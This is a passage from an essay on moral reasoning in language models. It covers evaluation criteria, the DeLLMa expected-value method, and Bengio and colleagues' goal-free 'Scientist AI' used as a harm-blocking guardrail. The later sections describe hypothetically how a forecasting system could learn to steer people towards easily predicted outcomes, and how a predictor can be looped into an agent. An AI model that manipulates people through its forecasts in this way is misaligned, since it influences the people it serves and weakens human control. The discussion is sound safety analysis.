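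The first finding shows that essays understate what models can recognise. I am less persuaded by the second. A more general criterion is easier to meet, so the scores were bound to rise. Two of the models being scored also proposed and reviewed the new wording. Under that wording, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2, which suggests that the revised test no longer does much to separate strong reasoners from weak ones. Zhu and Lazar note that nobody has scored human essays in the same way, so a score of 60% could be better or worse than a person's.

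One test of moral reasoning in language models divides it into identifying the relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing these, and recommending an act. The test does not include forecasting or check whether the consequences a model mentions are likely. Forecasting may matter, because about 36% of the points that experts listed and models missed concerned consequences, harms or benefits, compared with about 15% of the points that models listed and experts missed. These figures are rough because another language model labelled the points. A better test would use cases whose outcomes are known but hidden from the model, and would score the forecasts against the outcomes and the reasoning against the criteria.

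Inconsistent answers raise the same problem. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small models three versions of the same dilemma and instructed them to keep to one ethical theory. They translated the answers into formal logic and found contradictions in as many as 78% of comparisons for some combinations of theory and scenario. When a model's answers contradict each other about whether to lie, they may differ on what honesty requires or on what the lie would do. The translation separates factual statements from statements about what one ought to do, so counting the two kinds of contradiction separately would be an easy way to find out.

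### Making a model fill in the table

Instead of diagnosing a mixed verdict afterwards, one can make the model produce the estimates first. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, do this for practical decisions, such as which fruit a farmer should plant to earn the most next year. The method has four steps:

1. The model lists the unknown factors that matter, such as the weather, and a few possible values for each.
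2. It rates each value on a scale of six phrases from "very likely" to "very unlikely", which the program converts into probabilities.
3. It ranks combinations of an act and a state of the world by how well they serve the user's goal, and the program turns the rankings into numerical values.
4. The program calculates each act's expected value and picks the highest.

Even five factors with three values each give 243 possible states, so the program draws a sample instead of listing them all. On decisions in farming and finance, Liu and colleagues report accuracy up to 40% better than that of other methods, including asking the model directly and asking it to reason step by step. They also tested the parts separately, comparing the forecasts with real data and the rankings with people's rankings. Because the last step is arithmetic, the stated estimates produce the verdict, and a user who disagrees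 with an estimate can change it and recalculate.

However, the division falls in a different place from the Andersons'. The probabilities cover only background conditions such as the weather. To rank "apples in a dry year" against "pears in a wet year", the model has to estimate how much each would earn, so it predicts the effects of the act in the step that is supposed to state values. A farmer who gets bad advice may see that the weather probabilities are sensible and still not know whether the model predicted the harvest wrongly or ranked the outcomes by the wrong goal.

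The third step has another weakness. The program assumes that outcome i ranks above outcome j with probability

e^(uᵢ) / (e^(uᵢ) + e^(uⱼ)),

and finds the values u that fit the rankings best. This measures how *consistently* one outcome beats another, not by how much. If the model always ranks a profit of $100,000 above one of $99,000, and both above bankruptcy, the rankings contain no sign that the second gap is far larger than the first. The program also treats the factors as independent, so it can underestimate the chance that a drought and a fall in prices come together. Both shortcuts matter most for rare disasters, where a moral adviser can least afford them.

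Farming and investment are easy tests in one respect, because the goal is money and everyone can later see how much each choice earned. A hospital could use the same four steps to divide nursing hours between Ann and Ben, but the third step would require deciding how to compare their suffering, and no later record would show whether that decision was correct.

### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose separating the tasks far more completely. They argue that it is too dangerous to build highly capable AI agents before anyone knows how to control them. Their alternative, called Scientist AI, would explain and predict but would not pursue goals in the world. One part would form theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.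 People could use it for scientific research, to help build safer AI, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high.

Keeping such a system free of goals is hard because a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose that when the system announces a 90% chance of a medicine shortage, people hoard the medicine and a shortage follows 90% of the time. When it announces a 10% chance, people stay calm and a shortage follows 10% of the time. Both forecasts are equally accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one to give, and a system that picks one is in effect choosing how likely a shortage is. If a system is rewarded for forecasts that match what happens after people hear them, it might learn to steer people towards whatever is easiest to predict.

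The paper proposes several protections. One is a training objective that does not depend on the system's interactions with the real world, so the system is not rewarded for influencing events. Another is to ask only counterfactual questions, such as how likely a shortage would be if nobody ever saw the forecast. This question has a single answer, regardless of what the system predicts. But people who see the forecast then have to work out how their own reaction will change the likelihood of a shortage.

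The main objection is that people would not leave such a predictor without goals for long. Anyone can ask it which of a thousand acts would earn the most money, do that act, and ask again. A short program could automate this, and the program and predictor together would be an agent. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016, against earlier proposals of this kind, that competition would push people to build agents because agents are more useful. He also argued that agents would become better at predicting, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. This fits the case of Ann's test, where only a machine that cared about Ann had any reason to learn whether A would help her.

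I think this is a serious objection to relying on the design for safety, unless laws or the companies themselves restrict who may connect the predictor to other systems, and to which ones. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that prediction and choice are separable. If a few lines of code can turn a predictor into an agent, someone can build the predictor first and add the choice rule later, which is roughly what the Andersons said. The guardrail still needs a definition of harm and a limit on its probability, and the predictor cannot supply either. A limit of 1% would block an operation that carries a 2% risk of death, even for a patient who will certainly die without it.
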